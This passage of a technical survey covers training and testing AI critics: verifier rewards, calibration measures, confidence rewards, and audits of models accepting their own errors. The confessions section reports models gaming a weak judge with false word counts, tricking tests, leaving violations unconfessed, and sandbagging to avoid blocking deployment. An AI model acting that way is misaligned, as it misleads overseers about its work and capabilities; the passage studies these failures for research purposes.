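For biographies, the critic quotes a claim and gives the number of its sentence. A language model confirms that the sentence contains the claim, and then a program checks the claim against Wikipedia. Without the first check, the critic could get credit for misquoting. For example, if a text gives 1937 as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened, the critic could report that it gives 1912, and the program would find that 1912 is wrong. For code, the critic supplies only an input that should make the code fail. The system runs a reference solution to get the expected output, so the critic can't invent it.

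In tests on eight-sentence biographies, training with *RLAC* raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. A method that checked every fact reached 87% but needed 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for *RLAC*. When the researchers gave a smaller model random results instead of real checks, its accuracy fell slightly below its starting level.

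The critic also has to keep training. With a frozen critic, the smaller model got a slightly higher share of its facts right than with a critic that kept learning (82.5% versus 81.7%), but it did so by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. On coding tasks, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% in three rounds, while the share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept learning.

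This critic finds likely faults but doesn't judge whether an answer is good enough. Its instructions always require it to name a fault, and it gets no reward for recognising a correct answer. After 16 rounds on biographies, about 60% of the facts it flagged were correct. A system that uses the critic to accept or reject answers therefore still needs the outside check when it answers.

Proofs can also have an outside check during training. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had models pair each sentence of a proof with a formal step that Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, could test. The first step that fails and all later steps get the label "incorrect". They produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human graders, then trained critics that read only the ordinary sentences. The reward for a proof that contains an error is

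0.7 · (share of right steps marked right) · (share of wrong steps marked wrong) + 0.3 · (1 if the overall verdict is right)

If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and the critic flags only step 6, it earns 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. It earns nothing if its verdict contradicts its own labels. The reward measures whether the critic locates the faults, but not whether it explains them correctly.

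Lean checks only the formal step, which may fail even when the sentence is sound. The researchers had a second model filter out such cases, but many remained. In each of the two largest groups of supposed mathematical errors, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Even so, training on the labels raised a 4-billion-parameter critic's accuracy on IMO-level proofs, averaged over valid and invalid ones, from 53.8% to 66.4%. The same training on human labels raised it to 57.0%. On another benchmark, which tests finding errors in maths solutions, the critic trained on human labels did better, scoring 83.0 against 74.9.

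### Rewarding self-reports separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own faults even when nobody has labelled them. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, then is told to write a "confession" that lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate model rewards the confession for honesty alone. Admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, and the confession's reward trains only the confession. DeepSeek's combined reward, in contrast, is meant to improve the proof as well. OpenAI notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

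In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them half the time, and 22% if it broke them a fifth of the time.

The judge can be fooled, so a model might learn to write convincing denials. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than trying to solve the task. But if the judge would accept a false denial half the time and an admission with evidence more than half the time, confessing honestly has a higher expected reward than denying.

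OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to put false word counts such as "(12)" after them. During training, the judge became worse at spotting sentences of the wrong length. The same judge graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its length violations.

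Most of the missed faults came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't detect its mistake. A confession is therefore least useful for an error like the one about the bridge, because a model that treats 1933 as the correct opening year won't report it as a mistake.

Barak and colleagues found that training generally made confessions more likely to state a violation clearly, but seemed to make them worse on a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a high score that would have blocked its deployment.

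## Making the score a probability that can be trusted

A critique can show a reader where a proof fails, but a system that releases or withholds answers automatically needs a number. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should release an answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. A score threshold of 0.8 does this only if the critic's scores are calibrated.

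### Measuring calibration on ten answers

A builder measures calibration by grouping answers with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the fraction of its answers that are correct. This reliability table shows ten invented answers, six of which are correct.

| Score | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 |
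| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.16

Real critics give many different scores, so the builder has to sort them into bins. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses ten bins of equal width, which would keep the three groups above apart. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin would hold eight answers with an average score of 0.75, and 75% of them are right. Its gap would be zero and ECE would fall to 0.04 although the critic hasn't changed, so an ECE means little unless the reader knows which bins were used.

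Small samples distort ECE too. In a group of four answers, the share of correct answers can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a group with an average score of 0.9 will show a gap of at least 0.1 even if the critic is perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between score and outcome, and it needs no bins. At a score of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The squared gaps for the ten answers add up to 1.76, so the Brier score is 0.176.

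Now replace the critic with one that gives every answer 0.6, the generator's average accuracy.

| Critic | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.176 | 0.75 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The constant critic has a perfect ECE but a worse Brier score, because the Brier score also depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Poor calibration accounts for only 0.026 (the weighted average of the squared gaps) of the original critic's Brier score of 0.176. The other 0.15 would remain even if every group's score matched its share of right answers.

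### Rescaling the scores after training

A builder can often reduce the calibration part without retraining the critic. The usual method takes labelled answers that the critic hasn't trained on and fits a simple function from old scores to new ones. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, *T*:

new score = σ(log-odds of the old score / *T*)

With *T* = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, which matches the share of correct answers in the table. But 0.6 becomes 0.55 and 0.2 becomes 0.33, which moves both further from their shares in the table. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, so it can't fix a critic that is overconfident about some answers and underconfident about others. With enough labels, the builder can instead replace each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the scores, so it leaves AUROC unchanged.

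A critic trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers needs a different correction. This one multiplies the odds of the critic's score by the generator's odds of being right, which are 9 to 1 if the generator is right 90% of the time.

These corrections can fail when the questions change. Suppose answers with a score of 0.9 were right 75% of the time on the maths problems used for fitting, but only 40% of the time on obscure trivia. The function still turns 0.9 into 0.75, because its only input is the score. The builder can adjust the odds again if only the generator's overall accuracy has changed, but needs new labels if the same evidence is now a stronger or weaker sign that an answer is right.

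Critics trained separately on one kind of question have the same weakness. Damani and colleagues trained a probe on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its ECE was 0.10 on new questions of that kind but averaged 0.38 across six other benchmarks. In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a separate confidence estimator for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model mostly lost its ability to rank answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.83 on maths to 0.57 outside maths, while its ECE rose only from 0.20 to 0.24. Zhang and colleagues' probe kept its ability to rank answers but lost its calibration, so a builder needs to test both on the new questions.

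A new tool can also change how confident a model is. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a small Qwen model's average confidence, with and without tools, on questions it got wrong. This rose from 0.88 to 0.95 on one set of factual questions after training with web search, but fell from 0.97 to 0.89 on maths problems after training with a code interpreter. The researchers suggest that failed code gives the model a sign that something is wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns something.

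### A reward for accurate confidence

Another approach is to make calibration part of the generator's training. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a certain answer. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

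where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* · (1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*) · *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability maximizes the average reward. With *p* = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.20.

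A model that states its true probability *p* of being right earns an average reward of *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An absurd answer with a confidence of 0 would make the confidence perfectly accurate, but it would earn no reward.

This doesn't work for every measure of calibration. Suppose the reward used the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome instead of the squared error. An answer with *p* = 0.6 and an accurate confidence would then get a reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get 0. The model would do better by failing on purpose whenever *p* was below about 0.65. The squared error avoids this because it can never exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

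Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, often after removing paragraphs needed to answer them. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with adding a second model of the same size to score the answers.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other benchmarks: accuracy | Six other benchmarks: ECE | Six other benchmarks: AUROC |
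|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model as critic | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, much of the gain came from getting the average confidence right. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, and a critic that always output the model's accuracy of 62% would have scored 0.24. On the other benchmarks, the ranking carried over well and RLCR more than halved the ECE to 0.21, but that is still too large for a system that relies on exact thresholds.

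RLCR's advantage over a separate critic was less clear after training on maths. Both had an ECE of 0.10 on maths problems, and the separate critic had a higher AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67). RLCR did slightly better on other subjects and needs only one model.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When told to skip the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 and wrote fewer than half as many tokens.

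### When low confidence removes the reward for being right

Xuan and colleagues pointed out in January 2026 that under RLCR, a right answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with that confidence. More generally, at any confidence *q*, a right answer gets 2*q* more reward than a wrong one. A model that has learned to state a confidence of 0.05 therefore gains only 0.1 by being right. It would get more reward by raising both its confidence and its accuracy, but training may not lead it to do so.

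They saw this in models that answer questions with a search engine. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a 3-billion-parameter model was 43.1% accurate after training on correctness and 22.3% after training with RLCR's reward. Its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.09, because a model that is often wrong is still well calibrated if its confidence is equally low.

Their margin-separated reward guarantees that a right answer always earns at least 1 more than a wrong one:

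right answer: 1 + β₁ · (1 − (1 − *q*)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ · *q*²

Accuracy rose to 45.5%, but ECE was 0.30, more than three times as high as with RLCR. Reducing RLCR's penalty to a third gave almost the same result, with 44.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.31. The two weights also need care. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives a best confidence of

*q* = β₁*p* / (β₁*p* + β₂(1 − *p*))

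which equals *p* only if β₁ = β₂. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns most by stating 75%.

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two rewards separate. The correctness reward trains only the solution's tokens, and the squared error trains only the analysis and confidence tokens. Training compares a right answer's confidence reward with the average for right answers to the same question, and a wrong answer's with the average for wrong ones. Otherwise a confidence statement could be rated poorly merely because it followed a wrong solution.

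On maths, using separate rewards did about as well as RLCR for a 7-billion-parameter model, and it also made the logarithmic penalty usable. When the researchers used that penalty in a single combined reward, training often produced a model that stated extremely low confidence and refused to answer, as the calculation above predicts. With separate rewards, the logarithmic version reached 76.7% accuracy on a set of competition maths problems with an ECE of 0.03, after twice as many training steps as the squared-error version.

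### Stated confidence clusters on a few values

A model can learn only from the confidence values it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before this kind of training, three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses and were usually confident even when wrong.

Reinforcement learning changes such habits slowly. The push towards a confidence value equals the probability that the model states that value, multiplied by how far the value's expected reward exceeds the model's average reward, so a value the model never states gets no push. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.5 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.5 is then about 0.002. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push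 would be 0.05, or 25 times as strong.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths benchmark than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence:

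target = 0.5 · (share of the 50 answers that are right) + 0.5 · *c*

If 30 of the 50 answers are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one gets 0.3. These targets average 0.6, the model's success rate on the question. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, the researchers draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from every answer but reasoning only from the right ones, so it isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

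This first stage isn't enough by itself. Fine-tuning lowered the model's AUROC on subjects other than maths from 0.66 to 0.61, and adding reinforcement learning with RLCR raised it to 0.71. Starting from CalibSFT also lowered the average ECE of the four other reinforcement learning methods the researchers tested.

### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, blame the written number itself. A sampled number varies from one attempt to the next, and training can only reward or penalise the number that came out. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and computes the confidence from their logits after the answer and the written analysis:

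*q* = σ(ℓ<sub>H</sub> − ℓ<sub>L</sub>)

This is the "True"-token score with reserved tokens in place of words. The confidence is now a smooth function of the model's weights, so training can directly compute how to change each weight to reduce the squared error. When CREDO trains the model to solve problems, it also gives more weight to answers whose outcome differs from the predicted confidence, such as confident mistakes.

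The squared error uses a mixed target like CalibSFT's. This target makes training steadier but biases the confidence, so it doesn't guarantee calibration in the strict sense. Fan and colleagues show that the score minimizing this error lies between the answer's chance of being right and the model's success rate on the question. For example, if an answer has a 90% chance of being right and the model gets the question right half the time, the best score is about 0.73, given equal weights and eight attempts per question.

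CREDO's scores are much finer than written ones. On maths, they provide 372 distinct thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. But finer scores alone don't explain CREDO's lower ECE. When the researchers replaced RLCR's sampled number with an average over the possible digits, its AUROC on maths rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but its ECE stayed at 0.16.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee's method, published in October 2026, asks the model for a second number, *r*, its confidence that the reasoning is sound. They subtract an extra penalty from RLCR's reward:

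right answer: λ₁ · (*q* − *r*)²

wrong answer: λ₂ · *r*²

Training penalizes the model for a right answer if its confidence in the answer differs from its confidence in the reasoning, *r*. It penalizes a wrong answer more if the model had high confidence in the reasoning. No one labels the reasoning as sound or unsound, so *r* is only the model's own estimate.

With the combined reward, *p* is no longer the best confidence to state. If both weights are 0.5, for example, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 54%. This bias can help an overconfident model, but it can't fully explain the results. In the researchers' tests outside maths, the penalty on wrong answers alone gave the lowest ECE, 0.15, even though the best *q* with that penalty is still *p*. Using both penalties gave 0.16 and RLCR gave 0.20. The penalty on right answers alone gave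 the highest ECE, 0.21, but also the highest accuracy of the four.

### Where the results disagree

Each pair in the table lists the RLCR result first and the proposed repair's result second. Models and benchmarks differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a pair.

| Repair | Accuracy, trained domain | ECE, trained domain | ECE, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-separated reward (Xuan and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter model) | 22.3% → 45.5% | 0.09 → 0.30 | 0.03 → 0.19 |
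| Separate rewards (Pavlenko and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model) | 75.0% → 75.1% | 0.04 → 0.03 | 0.09 → 0.13 (harder maths) |
| CalibSFT before RLCR (Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B) | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| CREDO (Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B) | 68.2% → 75.3% | 0.16 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.12 (maths after training on code) |
| Confidence in reasoning (Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B) | 66.0% → 66.1% | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.17 |

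CREDO's figures for its trained domain come from a single run, while RLCR's in that row are averages over three.

The researchers disagree most about whether RLCR makes models less accurate. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR lowered the accuracy of Xuan and colleagues' smallest model by 21 points on Natural Questions. Their 7-billion-parameter model gained four points there but lost 16 on a different set of factual questions. Damani and colleagues found a loss of about one point on HotpotQA, and Wang and colleagues found a gain of about one point on maths. The largest losses come from models that search for facts, but Lee and Lee also measured a seven-point loss on maths for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A builder should therefore compare accuracy with and without RLCR on any task.

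The failures are also opposites. Xuan and colleagues worry that low confidence makes a right answer worth too little, while Wang and colleagues' models hardly ever stated low confidence. Both could be true, because training strongly pushes a model that is mostly wrong to lower its confidence, while one that is mostly right can keep stating high values with little penalty.

Fan and colleagues argue that no change to the reward can remove the problems of having a model write its confidence as a number. But CalibSFT, which keeps the written number, reached about the same ECE on maths as CREDO, with the same base model and training problems. CREDO had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.86, though the test problems weren't the same. No one has shown whether the form of the confidence matters more than the range of confidence values at the start of training.

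### Calibrating without labels

All these methods need labelled answers. Without them, a builder can still detect some overconfidence by adding up the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers. Suppose a model asked about the Golden Gate Bridge states an average confidence of 0.8 when it answers 1933, 0.5 when it answers 1937 and 0.2 when it answers 1936. At most one of these years can be right, so the total should be no more than 1. It is 1.5, so at least one of the numbers is too high.

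Damani and colleagues applied this test to RLCR. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA and above 1 on the less familiar benchmarks, though lower than for the model trained on correctness alone. So the test detected the loss of calibration on new questions without labels.

Dividing each number by 1.5 would make the total 1 and lower the confidence in 1933 to 0.53, but the wrong year would still rank first. A model that always answers 1933 with a confidence of 1 passes the test without any adjustment. Training the score to match the share of samples that agree has the same weakness, because if seven of ten samples give 1933, the model learns to assign that wrong answer a score of 0.7.

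## Testing whether the critic catches the generator's own errors

A critic can accept most of its own generator's mistakes even if it looks accurate and well calibrated on a benchmark. The builder has to test it on the generator's actual answers to find out whether it does.

### The protocol

Jin and colleagues, in their study of medical images, use a procedure that works for almost any critic:

1. The generator answers every question, and the tester saves the answers unchanged.
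2. The critic gets each question and saved answer in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the answer, and gives a verdict. It never sees the reference answer.
3. Once all the verdicts are in, a reference check labels each answer right or wrong.
4. The tester works out the false acceptance rate from the wrong answers and the true acceptance rate from the right ones.

Saving the generator's answers ensures that two critics, or two versions of a prompt, are tested on the same mistakes. Otherwise one critic could do better just because the generator made errors that were easier to catch in that run.

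The labels also need to be checked. Jin and colleagues had a language model label each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, without showing it the image or the critic's verdict. An expert agreed with 98 of 100 labels. The critic from the first section accepts 90% of 700 right answers and 40% of 300 wrong ones. If 5% of the right answers are mislabelled as wrong, its false acceptance rate will appear to be 45%.

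Accuracy combines the share of correct answers the critic accepts with the share of wrong answers it rejects, weighted by how often the generator is right. Balanced accuracy removes this dependence on the generator by giving the two shares equal weight. A critic that accepts every answer or rejects every answer scores 50%.

The test also needs enough wrong answers to estimate the false acceptance rate precisely. With 100 wrong answers, a measured rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. A generator that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 2,000 questions to produce 100 errors. Several wrong answers to the same question add less information than the same number spread over different questions.

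### Own-error dependence and leniency

Suppose a critic accepts 67% of its own model's wrong answers. It may be lenient with every model, its model's errors may be hard for any critic to spot, or it may be especially bad at rejecting its own model's errors. To tell these explanations apart, every critic has to judge every generator's wrong answers. This table uses invented numbers to show the share of wrong answers that each of three models accepts.

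| Critic | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers | C's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| B | 33% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 67% |

Model A has the highest false acceptance rate on its own errors, but it accepts B's errors at the same rate. Model C accepts more of its own errors than of A's, but so do critics A and B, so C's errors are harder to spot. Only B shows own-error dependence, accepting 60% of its own wrong answers and 33% of A's, although critics A and C each reject A's and B's errors equally often.

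The comparison is easier in odds. B's odds of accepting a wrong answer are 1.5 for its own and 0.5 for A's, an odds ratio of 3. Jin and colleagues estimate this ratio with a logistic regression:

log-odds of acceptance = critic + generator + dataset + own

Each term is estimated from the verdicts. The last term has a separate value for each critic and applies only when the critic judges its own model's answer. Its exponential is the odds ratio, and a ratio above 1 means own-error dependence. Further terms account for some questions and answers being harder to judge than others.

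### Six models judging medical images

Jin and colleagues' audit, VeriMap, covers six small open models that read images, three of them built for medicine. The models answered questions from five medical datasets, such as where a finding was or how many lesions there were, and then judged their own answers. For the odds ratios, all six models also judged one another's wrong answers without being told which model had written them. This took 122,364 judgements.

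The true acceptance rates below follow from the published balanced accuracies.

| Critic | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Own-error odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 97% | 92% | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 93% | 87% | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 83% | 77% | 8.53 |
| Lingshu-7B | 80% | 67% | 2.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 56% | 3.17 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 64% | 46% | 2.37 |
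| Average | 81% | 71.0% | |

On average, the critics accepted 81% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.15. If a generator is right 41% of the time, its accepted answers are right about 44% of the time. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the critics were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

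All six models showed own-error dependence. If a critic accepts half of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own comparable errors, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 90%. The critic with the highest false acceptance rate, HuatuoGPT-Vision, didn't have the highest odds ratio, so the two measure different things.

A critic might prefer its own model's answers whether they are right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them right. The models favoured their own answers in both cases, but the preference averaged 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). The difference ranged from −7 points for Phi-4 to +26 for Gemma, and no single model's odds ratio for the difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. These results are good evidence that the critics accept their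 own errors too readily, but weaker evidence that this goes beyond a general preference for their own answers.

### Hiding the answer and swapping the image

Jin and colleagues then looked at two simple explanations for the false acceptances. One is that seeing a proposed answer sways the critic. To test this, they had each model retry questions it had got wrong, without showing it the earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a separate count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were right.

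The other explanation is that the critic hardly uses the image. The researchers replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and type of task, then asked for a new verdict on answers the critic had accepted. If the critic relied on the right image, it should have rejected most of these answers after the swap. But it still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the correct ones. (These are averages over the 30 combinations. Pooling all the answers gives 74.3% and 79.6%.) The swap changed some verdicts, but it reversed false acceptances only slightly more often than true ones. The test is imperfect, because a very similar scan may show the same finding.

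Another of their tests needs no labels, so a builder can easily copy it. They took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and paired each with a different answer that Phi-4 gave when it solved the question again. When asked to judge the second answer, Phi-4 accepted that one too in 187 cases. It accepted both answers in 63 of the 68 pairs where one answer was yes and the other no.

### Five rounds of feedback

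False acceptances can do more damage when the generator sees the verdicts. In another experiment, the critic judged an answer, then the generator received the verdict and explanation and answered again. The researchers repeated this for five rounds, beginning with 6,000 answers, 200 for each combination of model and dataset.

Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the critic, while only 1.5% to 5.9% had become right. The instruction for the next attempt was to give "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict, so part of the drop may come from right answers that the generator changed.

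The researchers also report that 88% of the initially wrong answers were falsely accepted at least once during the five rounds. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a critic that accepted wrong answers at random 35% of the time would also reach 88% after five rounds. The share of answers that ended up both wrong and accepted is better evidence of lasting harm. With MirageCheck, the researchers' remedy (described in a later section), average accuracy stayed at about 41%.

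### How far the medical results carry over

The 71% false acceptance rate applies to small models reading medical images. When Jin and colleagues compared five models on samples of medical and everyday images, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on the everyday ones. They don't claim that medicine itself causes the difference.

The audit also doesn't include large commercial models or text-only questions. Own-error dependence may well occur there too, since it appeared in all six models despite large differences in leniency, but its size could be very different. A builder can reuse the study's test design but has to measure the rates again.

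### Planted errors and other models' errors

A good generator's natural errors are rare and expensive to label, so many tests instead use errors planted by changing a step in a correct solution, often with another model's help. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hard2Verify* that such errors may not represent the ones models really make. Planted errors are often easier to reject because they are less plausible.

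Other models' solutions contain errors that occur naturally, but testing a critic on them doesn't show whether it is more likely to miss errors made by its own model. Chen and colleagues compared their critics on solutions from a separate DeepSeek model. This is a good test of general checking, but it could overstate how well each critic catches its own model's errors.

Planted errors are useful when the aim is to present exactly the same mistake in two ways. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put each error either in the model's own turn of a conversation, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's turn. For example, the question might be what 1 + 1 is, and the planted answer 3. If a model corrects the user but not itself, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui measures the difference as

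blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model goes on to reach the right answer. On very easy questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reached the right answer 79.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 13.6% of the time when it was its own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.136/0.797, or 83%.

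This measure differs from a critic's blind spot, which is a set of errors the critic reliably accepts. A model that corrects 18% of the user's errors and 2% of its own has a blind spot of 89% by this measure, although it misses most errors in both positions.

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Reasoning models showed little or none. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average by 89.3% without training. On school maths problems, it raised the share of correct final answers from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% that models reached when the error was in the user's turn. But every test item contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

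Every error came from a source other than the tested model and was inserted into the conversation. A fixed rule created the errors in the 286 easiest questions, and GPT-4.1 put errors into 1,313 solutions to school maths problems. The remaining 448 solutions contain natural errors made by a different model. Tsui says that the 64.5% isn't an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use, so it shouldn't be cited as the share of natural errors that a model misses.

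Tsui also tested three small models on natural errors they had made and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's turn, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

| Model | Planted errors in school maths, corrected in the user's turn | Its own natural maths errors, corrected in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 90% | 6% |

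The natural errors came from harder problems on average. But even without the two olympiad-level sets, the models corrected only about 12% of the remaining natural errors. A builder who had tested these models only on planted errors would have greatly overestimated how many of their own errors the models could catch.

A fresh context has much the same effect as moving an answer into the user's turn, which is a good reason to include it in the protocol. But it isn't enough on its own, because Jin and colleagues' critics all worked in a fresh context and still accepted 71% of their own models' wrong answers.

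### Frontier models judging their own proofs

Pandit and colleagues tested critics on natural errors made by much stronger models. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 problems, mostly proofs, from ten recent maths competitions. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions that were kept. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or built on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right.

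The table shows how four of the 29 critics judged the steps. The percentages are calculated from the published scores.

| Critic | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |

The weaker critics failed by approving nearly everything. A benchmark with easier problems can hide this failure. One open 72-billion-parameter critic scored 78.3 at finding the first error on the older ProcessBench but 37.3 on the new problems.

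Each of the three generators also judged its own steps and those of the other two. Gemini rejected a smaller share of wrong steps in its own solutions than in the others'. This could reflect own-error dependence, but Gemini's errors may just be harder to spot, like those of model C in the invented table, since GPT-5 also did worst on them. All three critics found Claude's errors easiest to catch. With only three models and no estimate that separates leniency from the difficulty of the errors, the results can't establish whether any model is especially lenient with its own errors.

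Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps and 85% of GPT-5's. A critic that does this withholds more correct answers when it judges another model.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of its own steps that each model got right with the share it judged accurately. On most problems the second share was higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is encouraging but, as with RISE, needs a correction for guessing, because a critic that rejects every step scores higher than the generator on any solution in which most steps are wrong.

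These are 2025 models, so the exact rates are now mostly of historical interest, but newer critics still miss errors in proofs. In Kong and colleagues' 2026 test, GPT-5.5 accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs.

### Recognising hard questions and recognising wrong answers

A critic can pass a test on the generator's real errors by only recognising hard questions. In an example from the section on labelling, a critic ignored the answers and still had an AUROC of 0.90. To detect this, a tester can compute the AUROC twice, once over all pairs of right and wrong answers and once over only the pairs of answers to the same question.

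In this invented case, a generator answers an easy question and a hard one four times each.

| Question | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers | Same-question pairs in which the right answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.92, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.86 | 2 of 3 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.25, 0.22, 0.15 | 1 of 3 |

The two questions together have four right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. But nine of those 12 pairs compare a right answer to the easy question with a wrong answer to the hard one. When both answers are to the same question, the right one scores higher in three of six pairs, which is no better than guessing.

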